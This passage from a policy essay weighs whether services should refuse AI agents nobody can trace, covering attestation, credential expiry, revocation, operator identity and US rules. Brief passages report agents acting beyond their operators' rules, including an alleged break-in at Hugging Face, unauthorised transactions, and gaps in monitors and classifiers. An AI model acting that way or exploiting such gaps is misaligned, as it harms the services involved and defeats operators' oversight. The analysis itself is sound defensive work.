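Birkholz and colleagues describe how to avoid this by counting the time from when the verifier produced the result. With a five-minute threshold, the company would stop accepting the agent's requests at 12:05, no matter when it had issued the credential.

Short-lived credentials help much less if an attacker takes over the agent from inside the enclave. The launch measurement stays the same, so the agent can attest again every five minutes and receive a new credential each time. The company would have to detect the takeover from the strange orders.

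Expiry also can't take back a secret. Once an agent has decrypted the model weights, it can keep using them or pass them on. The company can avoid this by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling only the model's answers. For payments, it can keep the account password and make each transfer itself. Trustee can generate a secret when one is requested, so a broker could also issue short-lived credentials instead of a permanent one.

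Frequent credential renewal makes more work for the verifier. If 10,000 agents each renew every five minutes, the verifier has to handle about 33 appraisals a second for one service. A service could reasonably keep the shortest lifetimes for credentials that cover payments and private data, and let search credentials last for hours.

### Re-attestation and revocation

A service should ask for new evidence when something changes as well as when a timer runs out. Voit and colleagues list software updates, restarts and changes to the agent's secret keys among the events that call for new evidence. If access depends on a continuous connection, the service should discard the old claims when a restart breaks that connection.

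A company may also need to withdraw approval from an agent that hasn't changed, for example because the customer closed their account or a researcher found a flaw in the code or firmware. If credentials last five minutes, the company can change its policy and wait for the old ones to expire. For payments, it might prefer to check a list of blocked accounts and software before every transaction, so that a block takes effect immediately.

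Certificates need their own checks, because some practically never expire. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* includes a sample result for a network switch in which the certificates behind the device's reports last until 31 December 9999. If somebody stole the key that signs those reports, only revocation would stop verifiers from accepting it, so the result also includes the certificates' revocation status. In the same sample, the certificates for the firmware's reference values expired on 20 May 2026. A device can therefore fail a check because someone forgot to renew a certificate.

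A policy that is too strict about updates can also shut out healthy agents. Google marks the newest version of its Confidential Space system as "LATEST" for about a month. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* advises against requiring that label for long-running workloads. If Google released a new version while an agent was running, the agent would fail attestation the next time it refreshed its token, even though it hadn't changed. The service could instead accept any version with no known serious flaw.

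### When the verifier is down

The verifier might also become unreachable. Birkholz and colleagues count this as one of three ways the passport process can fail, along with bad evidence and a result that doesn't satisfy the service's policy. If every credential lasts five minutes and the verifier goes down at noon, all the agents will have lost access by 12:05.

If passports last longer, fewer agents lose access during a verifier outage. If they last an hour and agents renew them at evenly spread times, about half the agents will still have a valid one after a 30-minute outage. But those agents could also keep using an outdated passport for up to an hour, so the company has to decide which risk matters more for each capability. During an outage, it could keep public search open, let agents that recently passed read private data for another ten minutes, and refuse to release any model weights.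 A second verifier would make such choices less frequent, but the company would have to trust another party.

The company's records should distinguish an outage from a failed check. AR4SI has a separate score, -1, for a malfunctioning verifier. Sokolov likewise separates "expired" evidence from "contested" evidence, which doesn't match the reference values. An agent with an expired result should try again later, while a mismatch may need investigation.

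### Refusals and appeals

Some refusals will be mistakes. An operator may have installed a legitimate update before the verifier added its measurement to the approved list, or the verifier may have mistaken one firmware version for another. Neither RFC 9334 nor AR4SI defines an appeals process, so the service has to create one.

An operator whose request is refused first needs to know why. Voit and colleagues say that a service should return its reasons when it denies access, but real refusals can be terse. Trustee's broker distinguishes a requester that hasn't attested from one that has attested but isn't allowed the secret. The explanation in NVIDIA's sample refusal is just "Access denied by policy", which would leave an operator unsure whether to update the firmware, register the software or open an account.

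Detailed reasons for a refusal could help attackers. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who learns the appraisal policy may also learn about a system's defences. A service could give everyone it refuses a general reason, such as "outdated firmware", and share the details only with verified customers.

To handle appeals, the company should save the evidence, the verifier's result and the version of the policy it applied. A person can then rerun the check or ask a second verifier. If the first verifier made a mistake, the company may struggle to find out why, because AR4SI doesn't require verifiers to reveal the logic behind a score. The company could require this in its contract with the verifier.

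The company shouldn't grant access to model weights while an appeal is pending, because it couldn't get them back. If the service refuses a small payment, the operator could log in and approve it personally, so the purchase can still go through. An anonymous operator can correct a firmware problem as easily as anyone else, but can't pass the operator test without giving the company a name.

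## Whether untraceable agents should be refused

A service that is able to refuse untraceable agents still has to decide whether it should. The case for refusing them has four premises:

1. Some capabilities are dangerous in the hands of an agent that nobody answers for.
2. Attestation and identity checks can tell traceable agents from untraceable ones well enough.
3. Refusal keeps the capability from the agent, instead of sending the agent to another supplier.
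4. The costs to everyone else are proportionate.

If all four are true of a capability, services should withhold it from agents they can't trace. They are probably true of large payments and private records, and clearly false of public web pages. This supports refusing untraceable agents a short list of capabilities, but not shutting them out altogether.

### Known operators cause harm too

Some of the most expensive failures of automated software came from identifiable companies. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine*, put the losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion to $10 billion and blame a single automated agent. That agent was an automatic update to security software, not an AI model. CrowdStrike's contracts with its customers didn't prevent the outage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also had a known operator.

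On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, and two security agencies published ten practices for handling cases like the Hugging Face attack. They call these cases "SI control incidents" because a recent executive order makes federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised financial transactions among the agencies' examples. Under this definition the agent always has an operator, so requiring agents to have one can't prevent these incidents.

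Having an identifiable operator matters more after an incident. The incident response practices call for ways to block or end an agent's activity quickly, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that operators should confirm containment before the agent resumes work. If no operator is responsible for taking these steps, the agent's victims can only block its requests as they arrive.

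A known operator can also repay losses. In an invented example, a payment company lets 1,000 agents spend up to $100 each, and 2% of them commit fraud for the full amount:

**expected loss = agents × fraud rate × limit × (1 − share recovered)**

If the company recovers 80% of the money from known operators, it loses $400. If all the operators are anonymous and it recovers nothing, it loses $2,000. Known operators would have to commit fraud five times as often to cost the company as much, and the fear of getting caught should make them commit it less often.

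This reasoning applies to financial losses but not to harm that nobody can repay. If an agent helped someone make a biological weapon, identifying its operator afterwards would do little to repair the harm. A service that offers anything so dangerous has to restrict known operators too, so traceability can only be one of its conditions for access.

### The gaps in the evidence

An untraceable agent could avoid the checks by posing as a person. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that people often give agents their own passwords, which can make it hard for a business to tell the agent from its customer. If the password is stolen, tracing the agent leads to the victim. A service that refused openly anonymous agents but accepted those posing as customers would mostly penalize agents for disclosing that they are anonymous.

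Companies aren't much more careful with their own agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities and 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

Agents that delegate to other agents are even harder to trace. Suppose a customer allows a travel agent to spend $500 on a flight. The travel agent asks a booking agent to find one, and the booking agent asks a third agent to pay. The payment company may know who operates the third agent, but it also needs to know that the customer authorised the purchase and that nobody raised the limit along the way. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for delegating access, handles a single handover well but that no standard in use can verify a longer chain.

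The hardware evidence also has gaps. Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, attributes many of them to using chips for purposes they weren't designed for. For example, Intel designed SGX for desktop computers, and the industry then moved it to clouds where strangers share a processor. In 2022 researchers found vulnerable SGX machines that still had "trusted" status months after the flaws became public. In March 2026 a researcher extracted a root key from the hardware fuses of an Intel processor, and no software update can fix that. The blog also cites a survey in which 84% of respondents called checking attestation their top challenge with confidential computing.

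These hardware flaws weaken tracing less than secrecy, because tracing depends mostly on the customer's account. If a verified customer has signed an agent's key, the service still has that signature after someone breaks the chip. The customer could then claim that a thief copied the agent's key, which would be harder to believe if the enclave were secure.

How accurate the checks need to be depends on the capability. Suppose 10,000 agents apply and 100 of them are untraceable. The checks catch 90 of the 100 and wrongly refuse 3% of the other 9,900, or 297 agents. The service makes 3.3 mistaken refusals for each untraceable agent it stops. If each mistake costs $5 in lost business and wasted time, the checks are worthwhile only if stopping an untraceable agent prevents more than $16.50 of harm on average.

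At the 2% fraud rate from the earlier example, a $100 spending limit puts only $2 per agent at risk, so the checks would cost more than they saved. A $5,000 limit puts $100 at risk, and the checks would easily pay for themselves. But the fraud rate wouldn't stay at 2% for long, because thieves would send more agents once they learned that the company let anonymous ones spend money.

### Where a refused agent can go

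An agent can get around a model company's refusal by running an open-weight model on its owner's computer, or respond to a cloud provider's refusal by trying another provider. Customers for AI chips have recently found similar workarounds quickly.

In the early 2020s the US government tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of those chips. Companies headquartered in China couldn't buy the chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on them at new data centres in neighbouring countries. Some of the chips probably also went to China illegally. An October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for" Chinese companies but didn't expressly mention rented computing power. The government didn't publish a rule that expressly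 mentioned it until November 2026.

Advanced chips are expensive and come from a few manufacturers, so they ought to be among the easier capabilities to withhold. But an agent may need only one GPU, or none of its own if it calls a model over the internet.

Refusing an untraceable agent can still help even if the agent only moves to another supplier. It may have to pay more or accept a worse model, and investigators can concentrate on the few suppliers that still accept such agents. Identity checks already seem to hinder agents that try to spread, since models had particular trouble with them in the self-copying tests described earlier.

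Still, this is the weakest of the four premises. It is true of things that only one service can grant, such as permission to spend from an account that the service manages. For ordinary computing power, it would be true only if nearly every supplier refused.

### What everyone else would pay

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* sets out the objections of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group. Cloud companies would have to keep each foreign customer's name, address, phone number, and card number or cryptocurrency wallet. They would also have to record the network address, date and time of every visit, and give the Commerce Department the data on demand.

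Americans would lose privacy too, because a company can't tell which of its customers are foreign without asking all of them for proof. CDT also argued that the proposal would make companies disclose customer data that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, forbids them to disclose without legal process. It asked the department to drop the disclosure requirement or limit it to companies that the law doesn't cover, and to reduce what companies collect and how long they keep it.

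Requiring attestation also excludes people whose machines can't produce the evidence. Unmitigated Risk notes that Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors in 2021, so a newer laptop may be less able to attest to an enclave than an older one. A service that demanded enclave evidence for everything would favour agents in large data centres over those run at home.

The requirement would also give chipmakers a great deal of power, because they control the keys that the attestation evidence depends on. Gloria Z considers this dependence the hardest part of the technology to accept. A chipmaker could presumably shut out a whole generation of machines by no longer certifying them.

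A service can avoid much of this harm by asking for hardware evidence only where it needs to know about the machine, for example before it sends out model weights. A verified account is enough for a small payment, and someone with a ten-year-old laptop can open one. The loss of privacy is harder to avoid, because an account that can be traced to a person has to contain information about that person.

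### Google's abandoned browser check

In 2023, engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, a browser feature that would have applied attestation to ordinary web visitors to help websites detect bots and fake engagement. A website would have asked the browser for proof of what it was running on. An "attester", such as the maker of the device's operating system, would then have signed a token, which the website would have used to decide how far to trust the visitor.

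Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the plan, warning that efforts to detect non-human traffic could obstruct assistive technology, web archives and search engine crawlers. Other critics feared that websites would admit only approved browsers on approved devices, which would give Google, the maker of the most popular browser, some influence over its competitors. Google dropped the proposal that November and turned to a narrower version for media inside Android apps.

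The engineers had expected some of these objections. They considered making browsers withhold the token on a small share of visits, so that no website could realistically turn away everyone without one. A service can use the same idea to decide when to refuse agents. If it could tolerate admitting 5% of agents to a capability without any evidence, it probably doesn't need to refuse that capability to anyone. Admitting them would be tolerable for public search, but not for a hospital's patient records.

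Web Environment Integrity would have affected everybody who opened a web page, even just to read it. A check on agents that ask for money or private records would affect far fewer people. But if services demanded attestation from every agent that reads a page, they would revive most of the 2023 objections, because many of those agents will be working for people who would otherwise have read the page in a browser.

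### Safety checks inside the enclave

Gloria Z thinks that the choice between privacy and preventing misuse may be a false one. She proposes putting the safety checks inside the enclave, next to the data. For an AI company that serves its own model, this could work as follows:

1. The user's app checks the enclave's report, then sends the prompt in encrypted form.
2. Measured software in the enclave runs the prompt through a safety classifier before the model answers.
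3. If the classifier flags the prompt, the software passes it to a second enclave, which decides what to do under privacy rules of its own.
4. The software adds a summary to a tamper-evident log, including how much computing power the request used but not what the user wrote.

An auditor could check the code and the reports without reading anyone's conversations. The company couldn't read them either.

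One argument for this proposal is that outside monitoring doesn't work well on enclaves. Even the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes enclaves, concedes that many monitoring tools rely on inspecting a workload's memory, which an enclave prevents. The checks therefore have to run inside the enclave or do without seeing what's in memory.

The checks are only as good as the classifier, and Llama Guard missed nearly half of the unsafe content when Jin and colleagues tested it. A government could also order the company to flag political dissent, and the enclave would enforce that rule as reliably as the one against weapons recipes. Users could notice the change because the new code would have a new measurement, but they might not be able to find out what it did if the company kept its classifier secret.

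The proposal also doesn't work for an agent whose operator chooses the enclave, because that operator can leave out the checks. It therefore suits companies that control access to a model and want to offer privacy while keeping their safety rules. It makes monitoring less intrusive, but it wouldn't make untraceable agents traceable.

### Proving an identity without showing it

Gloria Z also suggests that a service could accept a zero-knowledge proof of age from an outside identity checker. The proof would show that a user is old enough without revealing a name or birth date. Such proofs are practical for small facts. They can also prove that a particular model produced an answer, but this makes the model several orders of magnitude slower.

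A proof of age wouldn't make an agent traceable, however, since it gives a victim of fraud nobody to pursue. A service that wants traceability needs a different fact, namely that someone has verified the operator and will name them if a court orders it. One way to arrange this is as follows:

1. An identity company checks the operator's passport and keeps the record.
2. For each shop, the operator's agent gets a different pseudonym, which stays the same from one visit to the next.
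3. The agent proves to the shop that the pseudonym belongs to a verified operator.
4. If the agent commits fraud, the shop gives the pseudonym to a court, and the identity company has to reveal the name behind it.

The shop can block a pseudonym and limit how much each operator buys, even if one operator sends a thousand agents. Because an operator has a different pseudonym at each shop, two shops can't use the pseudonyms to combine their records. Neither shop learns the operator's name unless something goes wrong.

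The arrangement moves the risk to the identity company, which could refuse to serve people it disliked and would hold a collection of passports worth stealing. Having several such companies would make refusals less of a problem but would also give thieves more collections to steal. An operator could still pay a stranger to pass the check, and the court would then get the stranger's name instead of the operator's.

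### Identifiers for agents

The idea of giving agents identifiers goes back largely to two 2024 papers by Alan Chan and co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and discussed how these measures could affect privacy and the concentration of power. *IDs for AI Systems* developed the identifiers in more detail, proposing an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, linked to information that others could look up before interacting with that instance. An investigator could learn whom to contact about an incident, and a user could check whether the system had a safety certificate.

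Chan and his co-authors expected some of the demand for IDs to come from the people and businesses that deal with agents. They thought IDs were most warranted where an AI system could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people. Those cases are close to the short list of capabilities for which it makes sense to refuse untraceable agents.

An identifier is only as reliable as its link to one agent. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, so nobody can enforce "one ID, one agent" without tying the ID to hardware. Attestation could provide that tie by keeping the ID's key inside one enclave. They also warn that a credential verifying what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave, since the same model can respond differently to the same input.

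### Who could refuse them

Cloud companies are in a good position to deny agents computing power, because they take the customer's payment and start the machine. They can't easily judge what a customer's enclave is doing, so in practice they would have to refuse anonymous customers rather than suspicious agents. A cloud company that does this alone also loses business to less strict competitors.

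Model companies can close accounts, and tool providers can require a credential before a tool responds. Many tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface in which authentication is optional. A tool provider that wants to refuse untraceable agents therefore has to turn authentication on, and a provider in a hurry may skip this step.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, which answers a NIST request for information about agent security, argues that MCP authentication should be mandatory. The consortium recommends running agents in attested enclaves, giving each one a short-lived identity tied to its code, and releasing keys only after attestation. It also asks the US government to define levels of "Confidential AI" and to require agents that can make financial transactions to keep their keys in certified security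 hardware or a TEE.

The consortium's members include chipmakers and cloud companies that sell this technology, and its stated purpose is to speed up adoption. A legal requirement to use TEEs would bring those members customers, so its recommendations need support from a source with less to gain. Its admissions are more persuasive because they go against its members' interests. It says that the protocols that combine attestation with encrypted connections vary in quality, that some are known to be vulnerable to replayed or relayed evidence, and that TEEs don't protect against all physical attacks.

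The proposed identity would show a service what code an agent runs, and could stop a rogue agent from impersonating a legitimate one. But it wouldn't solve the problem of untraceable agents, because an anonymous operator who ran approved code in a genuine enclave would get the same kind of identity as a bank would.

### Binding rules and proposals

Governments could make every supplier refuse at once, at least within their own borders. So far, the US measures closest to this subject are mostly proposals and voluntary guidance:

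| Measure | Date | Status | Whom or what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification for cloud services | January 2024 | Proposed | Foreign customers of US cloud companies |
| Remote access rule for AI chips | 19 November 2026 | Binding | Large-scale computing for companies from restricted countries |
| Remote Access Security Act | Before Congress in 2026 | Bill | Government authority over remote access |
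| Incident practices from NIST and two security agencies | 16 October 2026 | Voluntary | Agents that act without instructions in training or testing |
| NIST's tenets for agent identity | 27 October 2026 | Guidance | Agents of businesses and consumers |

The customer identification proposal comes closest to a general check on who rents computing power. According to Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, cloud companies would have to verify foreign customers, ensure that foreign resellers did the same, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compared this with checks that other industries already carry out. The department could also restrict access for foreign actors who use cloud services for attacks.

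The department took comments until 29 April 2024 and doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. Even if the rule took effect, it would identify the customer who rents a machine, not the agent that runs on it. An American could still rent a server without the full identity check that a foreigner would face.

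The remote access rule is binding, but it targets large-scale computing. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company from China or another restricted country. An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 of these units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. An untraceable agent on a single rented GPU would be far below it.

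The rule is still interesting as a model because it makes suppliers ask about their customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give companies the information they now need. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers. Silence would likewise count against a company that had promised to attest.

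The rule may also face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that selling computing capacity was outside its export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services.

None of the five jurisdictions that Otsuka and colleagues surveyed in April 2026 requires services to refuse agents they can't trace. The researchers found no federal law on AI identity in the United States, and no liability framework for autonomous agents anywhere.

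NIST is writing guidance that could eventually become common practice. In January 2026 it asked for information about agent security to help it develop voluntary guidelines, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. A month later it started a wider programme on agent standards, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes as industry-led.

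Earlier that month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had proposed a project to test existing identity standards on agents. They asked whether an agent's identity should depend on specific hardware, and how to link it to a human's. But they limited the first stage to agents inside businesses and left out "external agents from untrusted sources", the agents a public website would most want to refuse.

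Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the proposal drew more than 600 responses, and that on 27 October NIST published ten tenets that also cover consumers' agents. Under the tenets, every agent has its own identity, which can be traced to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal and temporary, the operator can revoke that access, and the agent can't alter the record of its actions. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet, and it hasn't yet published the practice guide that would show companies how to build such a system.
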